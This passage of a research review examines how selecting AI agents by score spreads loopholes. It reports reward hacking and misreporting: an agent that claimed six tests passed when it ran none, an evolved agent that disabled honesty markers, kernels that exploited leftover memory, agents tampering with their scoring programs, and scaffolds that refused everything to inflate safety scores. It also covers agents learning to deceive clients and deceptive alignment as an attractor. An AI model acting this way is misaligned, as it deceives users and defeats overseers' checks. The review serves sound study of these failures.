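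The benchmark has also lost much of its credibility since then. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Prior exposure can't easily explain why one scaffold beats another on the same model, since the model saw the same problems in training either way. The faulty tests are more of a problem for selection, because they reward an agent for guessing what the tests check instead of fixing the bug.

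All these results concern competence. Zhang and colleagues say they monitored the agents and found nothing harmful or malicious, but in the main experiments they did not score the agents on honesty or following rules. They suggest adding safety properties to the selection criterion, an approach that AgentBreeder takes.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment with a goal closer to honesty, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that didn't invent tool calls and results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this instead of calling its tools when its input became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

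To catch invented tool calls automatically, they had the agent's code add special markers to its existing records of real tool calls. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to imitate the markers too, so a checking function looked for markers in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for showing no sign of invention and, only if it passed that check, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

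Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67. Its lineage had developed a way to detect invented calls and remove them from the output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. Its code had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still invented calls, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the checking function found none.

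It is unclear whether anything in the system aimed at this result. The checking function was hidden from the agents while they edited their code, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format. The change could have been routine tidying that happened to disable the check. But Zhang and colleagues found that gaming became more common when agents could see the checking function, which suggests that some agents exploit a weakness once they know about it. Selection by score favours accidental and deliberate gaming alike. A team that kept only the top scorer would have kept the agent that disabled the check and discarded the one that had partly solved the problem.

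Unlike Ofria's digital organisms, which evaded their test by behaving differently inside it, this agent behaved the same way throughout but changed what the test could detect. Reading the code exposed the change, which running the same check on more tasks would not have done.

### High scorers can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving its own code, since that is a coding task too. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the scores that guide the search with how well an agent's descendants eventually did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlations on two benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. The highest accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' success.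 The true link may be somewhat stronger, because an agent's score on a few dozen tasks is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation.

Wang and colleagues proposed judging a parent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far. Their estimate is the share of test attempts that the clade has passed:

clade score = passes in the clade ÷ (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose that agent X passes 12 of 20 tasks and each of its three children passes 5 of 20, while agent Y passes 8 and each of its three children passes 11. X's own score is higher, 60% against 40%. But X's clade has passed 27 of 80 attempts (34%) and Y's has passed 41 of 80 (51%), so the new method will usually breed from Y. Like the lineage exponent in Harris's model, the clade's pass rate measures the success of an agent's line, not only of the agent itself.

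The clade scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with the descendants' later success. They ought to predict this better than an agent's own score does, because they are estimated from some of its other descendants. The practical gain was modest. The best agent solved 56.7% of SWE-bench tasks, against 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems, using less than half the computing time. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), that test had 60 tasks, so the agent solved two more tasks than one system and four more than the other.

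Wang and colleagues then changed both the model and the tasks, moving an agent evolved with GPT-5 mini to the larger GPT-5 and testing it on SWE-bench Lite. It matched the best officially checked agent designed by people. This is good evidence that the agent's competence carried over, although Lite and Verified come from the same parent benchmark and contain similar tasks.

A parent's record is weak evidence about its children even for the skill that the test measures, so there is little reason to assume that they will inherit a clean record on some other trait. A clade score also still counts passed tests. An agent that invents a cheat will get a lower clade score if the cheat disappears at the next rewrite. But if every descendant inherits the cheat, the whole clade will score highly, and the method will breed from it even more than a method that looks at single agents would.

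### Evolved code for graphics chips and mathematics

Developers can also use scores to select programs that are products in themselves. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, some of whose researchers also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to write and evolve kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system selected kernels for speed, provided that their output matched that of a trusted reference program. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions of common machine-learning operations.

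The company had published its kernels, and outside programmers began testing them almost immediately. One found that a showcased kernel was about three times slower than the standard code. Others traced some of the suspicious results to how the evaluation handled memory. The reference program ran first and left its correct answer in memory, so a kernel that did little or no work could return that answer and pass the correctness check in almost no time.

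Sakana acknowledged the problem within days, saying that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper. The original claims had rested on a large collection of kernels that had passed the test, but the number of passes added little evidence, because a single flaw in the test can let thousands of faulty kernels through.

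Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a better record, partly because its users expected problems. It keeps a database of programs, prompts a language model to improve some of the high-scoring ones, and scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They often evolved programs that search for a solution within a fixed time, instead of evolving the solution directly.

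AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. One problem is to find how small a set can be while containing a line in every direction, in a number system with finitely many elements. AlphaEvolve found a new construction. A second AI system proved that it works in general and a third checked a proof in a formal language, so the result could be trusted without relying on the score that had guided the search.

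The same searches repeatedly exploited weak scoring. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the scoring program checks it at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero only between those points passes, and may score higher than any valid function. Georgiev and his co-authors describe loopholes of this kind, where the program tests only finitely many points for a condition that must hold everywhere. They also report cases in which a cheap language model did the scoring and the search learned to exploit its errors.

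They responded by making the scoring harder to fool. Exact arithmetic removes the rounding errors that a candidate could exploit. Where exact calculation isn't possible, interval arithmetic bounds the error, and a cautious score assumes the worst value in that range. This slightly lowers the score of a sound candidate and gives no credit to one that depends on numerical error. The approach works well in mathematics because the target property has a precise definition, which engineers lack when they want an agent to be honest or useful.

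### Held-out tests in 2026

By 2026 researchers were evolving whole scaffolds, which they now often call harnesses, and had begun to ask whether the gains carry over to tasks not used for selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the most sceptical answer. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. The system evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, picked a winner using 10 others, and tested that winner on the remaining 34.

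Compared with the original harness, the winner scored 1.2 percentage points higher on Claude Opus 4.6, the same on GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower on GPT-5.4 mini, so it showed no gain on average. With only 34 test tasks, each worth almost three points, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But the result does count against taking a large gain during selection at face value.

Other results are more favourable. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one language model played text-based games, rewrote its own harness, and rewrote the strategy it used for rewriting. A fixed outer program ran the process, and the model could not alter the scoring or the division of tasks. On two sets of puzzles based on the game Baba Is You, the evolved harnesses scored 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 20% of tasks held out from the evolution. Zhou labels the 0.98 "best-test". If that means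 the best test score among several versions, the held-out tasks helped to choose the winner, and the score slightly overstates how well that harness would do on new tasks.

Zhou also reports gains of 15 to 39 points on four harder games, but the harnesses for those games evolved on the full set of tasks, so the gains do not test generalisation. Evolution gave no improvement on the hardest game, a version of NetHack. Zhou attributes this to the model being too weak to make progress, which left too little feedback for selection to use.

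*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its system extends the clade method by letting an agent compare two of its own attempts at different tasks before it edits itself, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that the first agent failed. Changing only the scaffold raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same scaffold, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9%. A strong model might also score highly with a plain scaffold, so transfer should be judged by how much the evolved scaffold added to its score.

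Borrowing between lineages also changes what selection can spread. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a trick passes only from parent to child. If a failing agent can study a successful one from another lineage and adapt its method, it may pick up a loophole as easily as a good practice. Liu and colleagues instruct the agents to extract general improvements, which may help, but this doesn't rule out a loophole that works on every task.

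Even a gain on held-out tasks can overstate real improvement. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits an observed gain into overfitting, test-time scaling, and a remainder that sets an upper limit on real, transferable improvement. Test-time scaling improves answers by using more computing time on each task, for instance by making several attempts.

In an invented example, a harness initially solves 40% of both the tasks used for selection and new tasks. After evolution, it solves 60% of the selection tasks but 52% of the new ones, so 8 of the 20 points gained are overfitting. The original harness solves 49% of the new tasks when given as much computing time as the evolved one uses, so another 9 points come from the extra computing time and at most 3 from a better design. Someone using only the held-out test would attribute all 12 points gained on new tasks to the design.

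*Harness-Delta Attribution* finds that overfitting or test-time scaling explains a large share of the gain in many settings. The same explanation may apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose winning agents made several attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents scored worse than cheaper ones.

Researchers have started to guard against these problems. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and keeps the other 450 for testing. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every round, so that an edit has to help with all of them, and then tests on five more. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes it harder for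 an agent to aim at, but the population can still adapt to it over many rounds because only rewrites that pass are kept.

### Whether deception is an attractor

Some researchers expect agents to do more than exploit occasional loopholes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes deceptive alignment as an evolutionary "attractor", a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points and to return to after a disturbance. An agent is deceptively aligned if it has different aims but behaves well under evaluation in order to pass.

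A pretender can pass tests as often as an aligned agent. On this argument, it can also leave more copies if pretending takes less effort than being aligned or leaves it free to gain elsewhere, and honest populations would then shift towards deception.

As in Harris's and Eicher's models, this works only if deceptive variants arise and survive copying. Keeping up two patterns of behaviour may also hurt an agent more than it helps. The survey argues for the attractor but does not measure it. Its experiments concern attacks that an outsider plants in an agent and that persist as the agent changes itself, not deception that arises through selection.

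*Evolving Deception* (2026) probably comes closest to testing whether deception is an attractor, meaning a state that populations reach from different starting points and return to after being disturbed. Its language-model agents revised their strategies in a competitive setting and became both more deceptive and more successful. That shows deception growing where it helps an agent win. To test for an attractor, researchers would have to start several populations at different levels of honesty, select them all by the same score, and see whether they ended up equally deceptive. They would also need to remove the deceivers from some populations and check whether deception came back.

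### How selection finds loopholes and keeps them

The agent that removed its markers, the kernels that returned a leftover answer and the functions that dipped between test points arose in the same way. A system tried many variants, and a few happened to meet the criterion without doing the task or needing to understand the loophole. Those few scored at or near the top.

More attempts make a rare change more likely to appear, as with the rare scoring bug in the mathematical models. If one code change in 200 happens to disable a check, there is a 53% chance that at least one of 150 changes, the number of rounds in the marker experiment, does so. Selection then makes that variant a favoured parent for later changes, whereas without selection it would be just one variant among many.

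People caught these loopholes by looking at something other than the score. Zhang and colleagues read the winning agent's code, outside programmers ran Sakana's kernels, and the mathematicians knew what conditions a valid answer had to meet. These checks were possible because other people could inspect or rerun the code and mathematics. An agent's report on a long task in a company's private files is harder to check, so a loophole in how the report is scored could last much longer.

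## Experiments that compare selection rules

Most of the searches in the previous section used one criterion throughout, so they can't show how the same agents would have turned out under another. In a few studies, researchers kept the model and tasks the same and changed how they scored or selected the agents.

### Selecting for two things at once

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, evolved multi-agent scaffolds, in which several copies of a language model play different roles and discuss a question before answering it. In separate runs, they selected for capability alone, for capability and safety, and for capability and unsafe answers. Every run started from the same seven designs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new scaffolds, and GPT-4o mini played the roles.

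Selecting on two scores requires some way to compare a more capable scaffold with a safer one. AgentBreeder uses the Pareto front. A scaffold is on the front if no other scaffold does better on one score and at least as well on the other. Suppose four scaffolds have capability and safety scores of (80, 30), (70, 60), (65, 55) and (30, 95). The third is not on the front because the second beats it on both scores, but the other three are.

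The fourth scaffold stays despite its poor capability because no other scaffold reaches 95 for safety. If it got that score by a trick, a scaffold that used no trick could displace it only by also reaching 95. AgentBreeder also groups scaffolds with similar code and keeps a separate front for each group, which preserves variety but leaves each scaffold with fewer rivals.

### What adding a safety score changed

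Rosser and Foerster measured capability with DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They measured safety with SaladData, a set of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques, and had a language model judge each response against a list of principles. The table shows the most capable scaffold from each run that selected only for capability, and the scaffold with the best combined score from each other run. All scores are out of 100 and come from questions that were not used for selection.

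| Selected for | Capability test | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | DROP | 72.3 | 39.4 |
| Capability alone | MMLU | 82.4 | 58.0 |
| Capability alone | GPQA | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| Capability and safety | DROP | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Capability and safety | MMLU | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Capability and safety | GPQA | 36.8 | 49.2 |
| Capability and unsafe answers | DROP | 67.7 | 18.4 |

On DROP, the safety score closely follows the selection criterion, but much of the difference between runs comes from how one picks the final scaffold. The most capable scaffold from each run scored 39 for safety after selection for capability alone, 46 after selection for both, and 74 after selection against safety. A Pareto front always keeps its most capable member, so even a run that selects against safety can contain a fairly safe scaffold.

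The paper's main result is that the chosen scaffolds scored an average of 79.4% higher on safety than the safest of the original designs, which scored 40.8. The rises in the three runs were 111%, 107% and 21%. Rosser and Foerster say that capability held steady or improved, by as much as 21% on GPQA, but the scaffold with that gain is not the one used for the GPQA safety figure. On DROP, the safe scaffold scored 62 for capability, while the best original design scored 78.

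The GPQA run also produced a scaffold that scored 95.2 for safety. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds like this one got high safety scores just by refusing any question outside their domain. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so a scaffold could answer multiple-choice questions, refuse everything else and do well on both criteria. Rosser and Foerster detected this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The scaffold scored 49.6 on it, while the original designs scored 85 to 87. With the scaffolds that relied on refusal excluded, the best one from that run scored only 8 points higher for safety than the safest original design, which is within the margin of error.

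The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the runs that selected for safety also used different mutation prompts. Those prompts gave Claude seven extra suggestions for making scaffolds safer, one of which was to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harmful patterns. A scaffold that applied this suggestion too broadly would refuse almost everything, so the prompts may have caused some of the gaming.

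Each combination of criterion and capability test also had only one run, and safety can vary a lot when no one selects for it. Rosser and Foerster tested scaffolds from ADAS, an earlier system that selects for capability alone. These scored 57, 76 and 61 for safety on DROP, MMLU and GPQA, each at least 17 points higher than the scaffold from AgentBreeder's capability-only run on the same test. One of the seven original designs scored 18 for safety in one experiment and the equivalent of 54 in another, a gap much larger than the stated margins of error.

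Rosser and Foerster also conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but their evidence is weak. The worst original design had a harm score of 76.8. Selection against safety raised this only to 81.6, and the margins of error overlap.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites AgentBreeder as evidence for the more modest and better supported claim that scaffold design affects safety. This seems right because the same model scored from 18 to 86 in scaffolds that did not refuse everything, although the cause of each difference is uncertain.

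### Locking the scoring program

Some agents can edit the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents do this on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether short texts are positive or negative. Each episode started with a fresh folder containing the training code, the data and the scoring program, and the agent could edit any of them. Atinafu and Cohen ran the same agents under different scoring rules, which shows what kind of scores a selection loop would receive, although they did not breed the agents.

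They counted a tampering attempt whenever an agent changed the scoring program or otherwise altered how the score was calculated or reported, and a leakage attempt whenever the training code opened the test data. To see whether tampering had worked, they compared the reported score with one from a trusted copy of the scoring program.

Agents with ordinary instructions to improve the score attempted tampering in 50% of episodes and leakage in none. Where tampering could affect the result, the reported scores tended to be higher than the true ones. When Atinafu and Cohen used the trusted copy for scoring, successful tampering fell to zero, but the median episode took about 25–31% longer.

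The 50% rate may not apply to other agents. The experiment used two small, old models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Two agent designs each ran half of the episodes, so one may have edited the scoring program every time and the other never. The log showed no leakage, but it could miss files opened by a separate process.

Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripts that tampered with the scoring program and accessed the test data. Locking the scoring program stopped only the tampering, blocking access to the test data stopped only the leakage, and using both defences stopped both.

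Locking the scoring program would stop selection from favouring agents that tamper with it, but would not remove those agents from the population. Suppose that half of 100 agents tamper, every agent's true score is 80, and tampering raises the reported score to 95. If engineers keep the top 50, all the survivors tamper. With a locked scoring program, every agent scores 80 and about half of the survivors still try to tamper. They may succeed if someone later runs them without the lock.

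Locking the scoring program also does not stop agents from gaming the score in ways that leave the program unchanged. The refusing scaffolds did not change the safety test, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent got its perfect score by no longer writing markers in its own logs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* therefore adds other safeguards that its agent cannot edit, including a scan of the agent's records for signs of gaming. It also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

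### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Selection rules can also differ in how they use a score. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to fine-tune a language model by score, one model writes several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies instead score many randomly altered copies of the model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared the two, using 30 altered copies at each step. They used the update rule from the opening section, which adds up the copies' random changes, each weighted by its rescaled score. The rescaled score of copy n is

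zₙ = (Rₙ − R̄)/s

Here Rₙ is the copy's original score, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the copies' scores.

For example, suppose four copies have random changes of +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 to a single weight, and score 6, 2, 5 and 3. The mean score is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the z values are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. The average of z times the change is 0.79, and with the paper's usual step size of 0.0005 the weight rises by about 0.0004. The poor copies affect the update as much as the good ones, because the rule moves the weight away from their changes. The rule updates billions of other weights in the same way, using the same few scores.

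Qiu and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking (also called specification gaming) on an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a correct short answer. If the correct answer was "Paris", any five characters would earn the full reward.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average of its group. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards with no penalty, and the researchers saw no reward hacking.

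The experiment was very small, with two training questions and eight test questions. One training question was 3 + 5, and the other was whether penguins can fly if all birds can. Qiu and colleagues trained with evolution strategies at three noise settings, four times each. None of the twelve runs showed hacking, but that result is still compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 22%.

Their main explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models, while reinforcement learning improves a single one. This is the same idea as survival of the flattest. Suppose a trick earns 1.0 with one exact set of weights but averages only 0.2 in nearby copies, while an honest method earns 0.9 and averages 0.85 in nearby copies. Evolution strategies will favour the honest method. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is more likely to find a trick by chance because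 it makes a random choice at every word, though they call for more direct evidence about the mechanism.

If the explanation is right, it applies only to tricks that fail when the model's weights change slightly. Refusing everything could survive such changes, since a slightly altered copy of a model that refuses everything will probably refuse too. Evolution strategies might then learn it as readily as reinforcement learning does. Testing this would require a reward with a loophole that models can still exploit after small changes to their weights, and the experiment on short answers did not include one.

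### Replications and forgotten abilities

Qiu and colleagues also compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, while GRPO with groups of 30 raised it by 21. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce that lead in its experiments on two models, where evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. It suggests that the earlier result may have depended on Qiu and colleagues' implementation of GRPO, their settings or their evaluation. If their GRPO was unusually weak on Countdown, its behaviour in the experiment on short answers may not be typical either.

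The replication also found that evolution strategies can make a model lose abilities. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), two small models forgot significantly more under evolution strategies than under GRPO, and the replication attributed this to larger changes spread over more of the weights. A random change alters every weight, including those that matter only for tasks the score doesn't measure.

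Qiu and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result. In their experiment on short answers, evolution strategies changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did at a similar reward. Hayes and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, cite another 2026 study with a similar finding, but that study measured outputs on the training task. A model's answers on that task could stay close to the original while its other abilities get worse, so both sets of results could be correct. For safety, it would be important to measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests after evolution strategies have trained it on something unrelated.

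Evolution strategies seem to preserve more variety in a model's answers than reinforcement learning does. Hayes and colleagues drew many answers to each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did well on the first answer, but those trained by evolution strategies usually did better with more than two tries. With enough tries, some of the original models also beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Variety is useful when a program can check the answers, but it may also bring more bad ones.

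### What a safety test removes and leaves

Suppose that of 100 agents, 60 comply with harmful requests, 10 refuse everything, and 10 refuse only harmful requests. The other 20 refuse harmful requests worded like those in the safety test but comply when the wording is different. Engineers first remove every agent that fails the safety test, then every agent that fails a helpfulness test.

| Kind of agent | At the start | After the safety test | After both tests |
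|---|---|---|---|
| Openly unsafe | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe only outside the test | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Refuses everything | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe and helpful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that is unsafe somewhere | 80% | 50% | 67% |

The safety test here cuts the unsafe share of the population from 80% to 50%, but the share of agents that are unsafe only outside the test grows from 20% to 50%. The helpfulness test then removes the harmless agents that refuse requests, so the unsafe share rises again. If an agent's hidden failures also make it more capable, for instance because it skips checks that a safer agent would run, later rounds of selection for capability will favour it.

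*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests a safety check that each agent must pass before producing the next version, although the paper's own tests mostly measured capability. A pass mark would give refusers less of an advantage than a Pareto front does, because an agent gains nothing by scoring far above the mark. The check would not remove the 20 agents that behave well only on familiar wording. New wording might catch them if the evaluators can recognise the harm, but in Eicher's simulations, changing the questions without improving the evaluators made matters worse.

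AgentBreeder can't show how many of its safe scaffolds were of this kind. Its final safety scores came from new questions in SaladData, the same benchmark that guided the selection. A better test would use harmful requests written by people who had not seen SaladData.

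## Experiments in which language-model agents compete or cooperate

The scaffolds and programs in the last two sections competed only through their scores, so the number of tests one agent passed did not depend on what the others did. When agents bid against one another or trade favours, each agent's result depends on the others' actions, and an agent can gain as much by misleading a rival or a customer as by working better. Since 2024, several research groups have run such experiments with language models, and false claims increased in some while cooperation spread in others.

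### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery times. A client agent picks the winner using only the bidders' public statements, and an auditor agent that can read the profiles counts the false claims. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs at least 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can look fully qualified without lying.

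After a session of five rounds, one bidder learns the result and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers tried this with six models. The table gives the results for instructions that did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with a false claim, before | Turns with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
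| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models moved in the same direction, but the size of the change is uncertain. The "before" figures match those from separate contests in which each bidder sent a single message. In those contests the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12%, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. In the multi-round contests the two win rates add up to 100%. If the "after" figures come from multi-round sessions, the format in which the agents revised themselves, win rates could have risen substantially without any revision.

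The starting figures for false claims are also doubtful. For Qwen, the paper reports false claims in 52% of turns and 88% of sessions, but the two percentages must be equal if a bidder sends only one message per session.

### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

The researchers conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In game theory, a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative T cannot gain a foothold in a population where nearly everyone plays S. If E(S,T) is the payoff to an S player who meets a T player, this requires

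E(S,S) > E(T,S), or E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T)

To test this, researchers would fill a population with deceivers, add a few honest agents and see whether the honest ones died out. The main experiments had no population and only one round of self-revision, in which only one bidder in each pair revised itself. They therefore measure what a revised agent gains against an unrevised rival. If both bidders revised themselves and the client always hired someone, one could win more only if the other won less.

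The six models were already deceptive before any revision, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions even though their instructions had not mentioned deception.

Stability also depends on what happens when the client discovers a lie, which the experiment leaves out. Suppose a contract is worth 10, a liar beats an honest rival 80% of the time, and two bidders of the same kind each win half the time. Suppose also that a liar that wins later loses an average of L through fines or lost business.

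- In a population of liars, each liar earns 0.5 × (10 − L) per contest and an honest newcomer earns 0.2 × 10 = 2. Lying is stable if L is below 6.
- In an honest population, each agent earns 5 and a lying newcomer earns 0.8 × (10 − L). Honesty is stable if L is above 3.75.

If L is between 3.75 and 6, both are stable, and the population keeps whichever it started with. In the bidding experiment L was zero, so a successful lie raised an agent's fitness with no offsetting loss, as in Harris's additive model.

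The researchers also compared honest and deceptive strategies, using three models and ten scenarios. They told some agents to improve by honest means, warning them that getting caught would ruin their reputation, although nothing in the game could damage it. They told others to win at any cost. The agents told to use honest means often won too, and Gemini won every contest.

However, these agents were not honest. After honesty-guided revision, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents revised without guidance, though the claims appeared in fewer turns. The paper treats the higher count as a sign of more intense rhetoric, but it defines the measure as a count of false claims. The agents' basic instructions also still allowed them to deceive, which contradicted the guidance.

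Researchers took strategies revised in one scenario and used them in nine others. Qwen won every time with its deception-guided strategy and 67% of the time with its honesty-guided one, while unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of the time. This is weak evidence that deception generalises better than honesty, because the two guided strategies differed by only three wins out of nine and both may have relied on false claims.

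GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. Two people reviewed 50 sessions to check its judgement. They agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and mostly agreed with it about which turns were deceptive. So the winning bids would probably have persuaded a person who had only the transcript, though a real client could ask for references or inspect the finished website.

The agents also judged whether their own statements were deceptive. After revision without guidance, they identified every deception that the auditor found. After deception-guided revision, the winning agents identified only 70% (Qwen) and 67% (Gemini).

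### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people (all played by GPT-4o mini) chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. In a second version, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

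This procedure trains a model on audience preference rather than selecting agents by survival. It discards losing messages, and each run updates one model instead of breeding from a population. It is still relevant because it can show whether selecting for what an audience likes also changes how truthful a model is.

El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the text-feedback results.

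| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone. This detail was not in the product description, and the audience had no way to check it.

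The figures in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and neater than it is. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these are Llama's results under two different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3%, the larger of the two gains, raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

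The extra false claims can't explain most of the models' competitive success, which El and Zou describe as a trade-off against alignment. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 percentage points more often than they would in an even contest, while the share with false claims rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only a small part of the gain, unless the checker missed most of the false claims. Qwen's pitches became less truthful but sold barely better, and Llama's posts became more popular and more truthful. In most of these cases, the false claims look more like a side effect of training than the reason the messages won.

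The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age, income and education instead of biographies. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric again increased, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

People also chose between pitches from the trained and original Llama models, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The trained model was therefore more persuasive to real readers too, but the test does not show how they would have reacted to the false claims if they had known the facts.

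### Generosity and reputation in the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which agents gain by helping one another, but each has an incentive to hold back. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so they can't directly return a favour.

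After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions, and the process continues for ten generations. Each gift makes the group richer but the donor poorer, so generous agents tend to be eliminated unless others give more to agents who have been generous.

Donors can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that earlier partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. A standard result says that helping only those with a good record can hold out against agents that never give when

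q · b > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor, and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. The rule is still vulnerable to agents that give to everyone. They do just as well while everyone cooperates, but if they become common, selfish agents can live off them.

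Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. In some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it grew for a while and then collapsed. The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the other two began with 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern is what we would expect if both generous and selfish populations can be stable.

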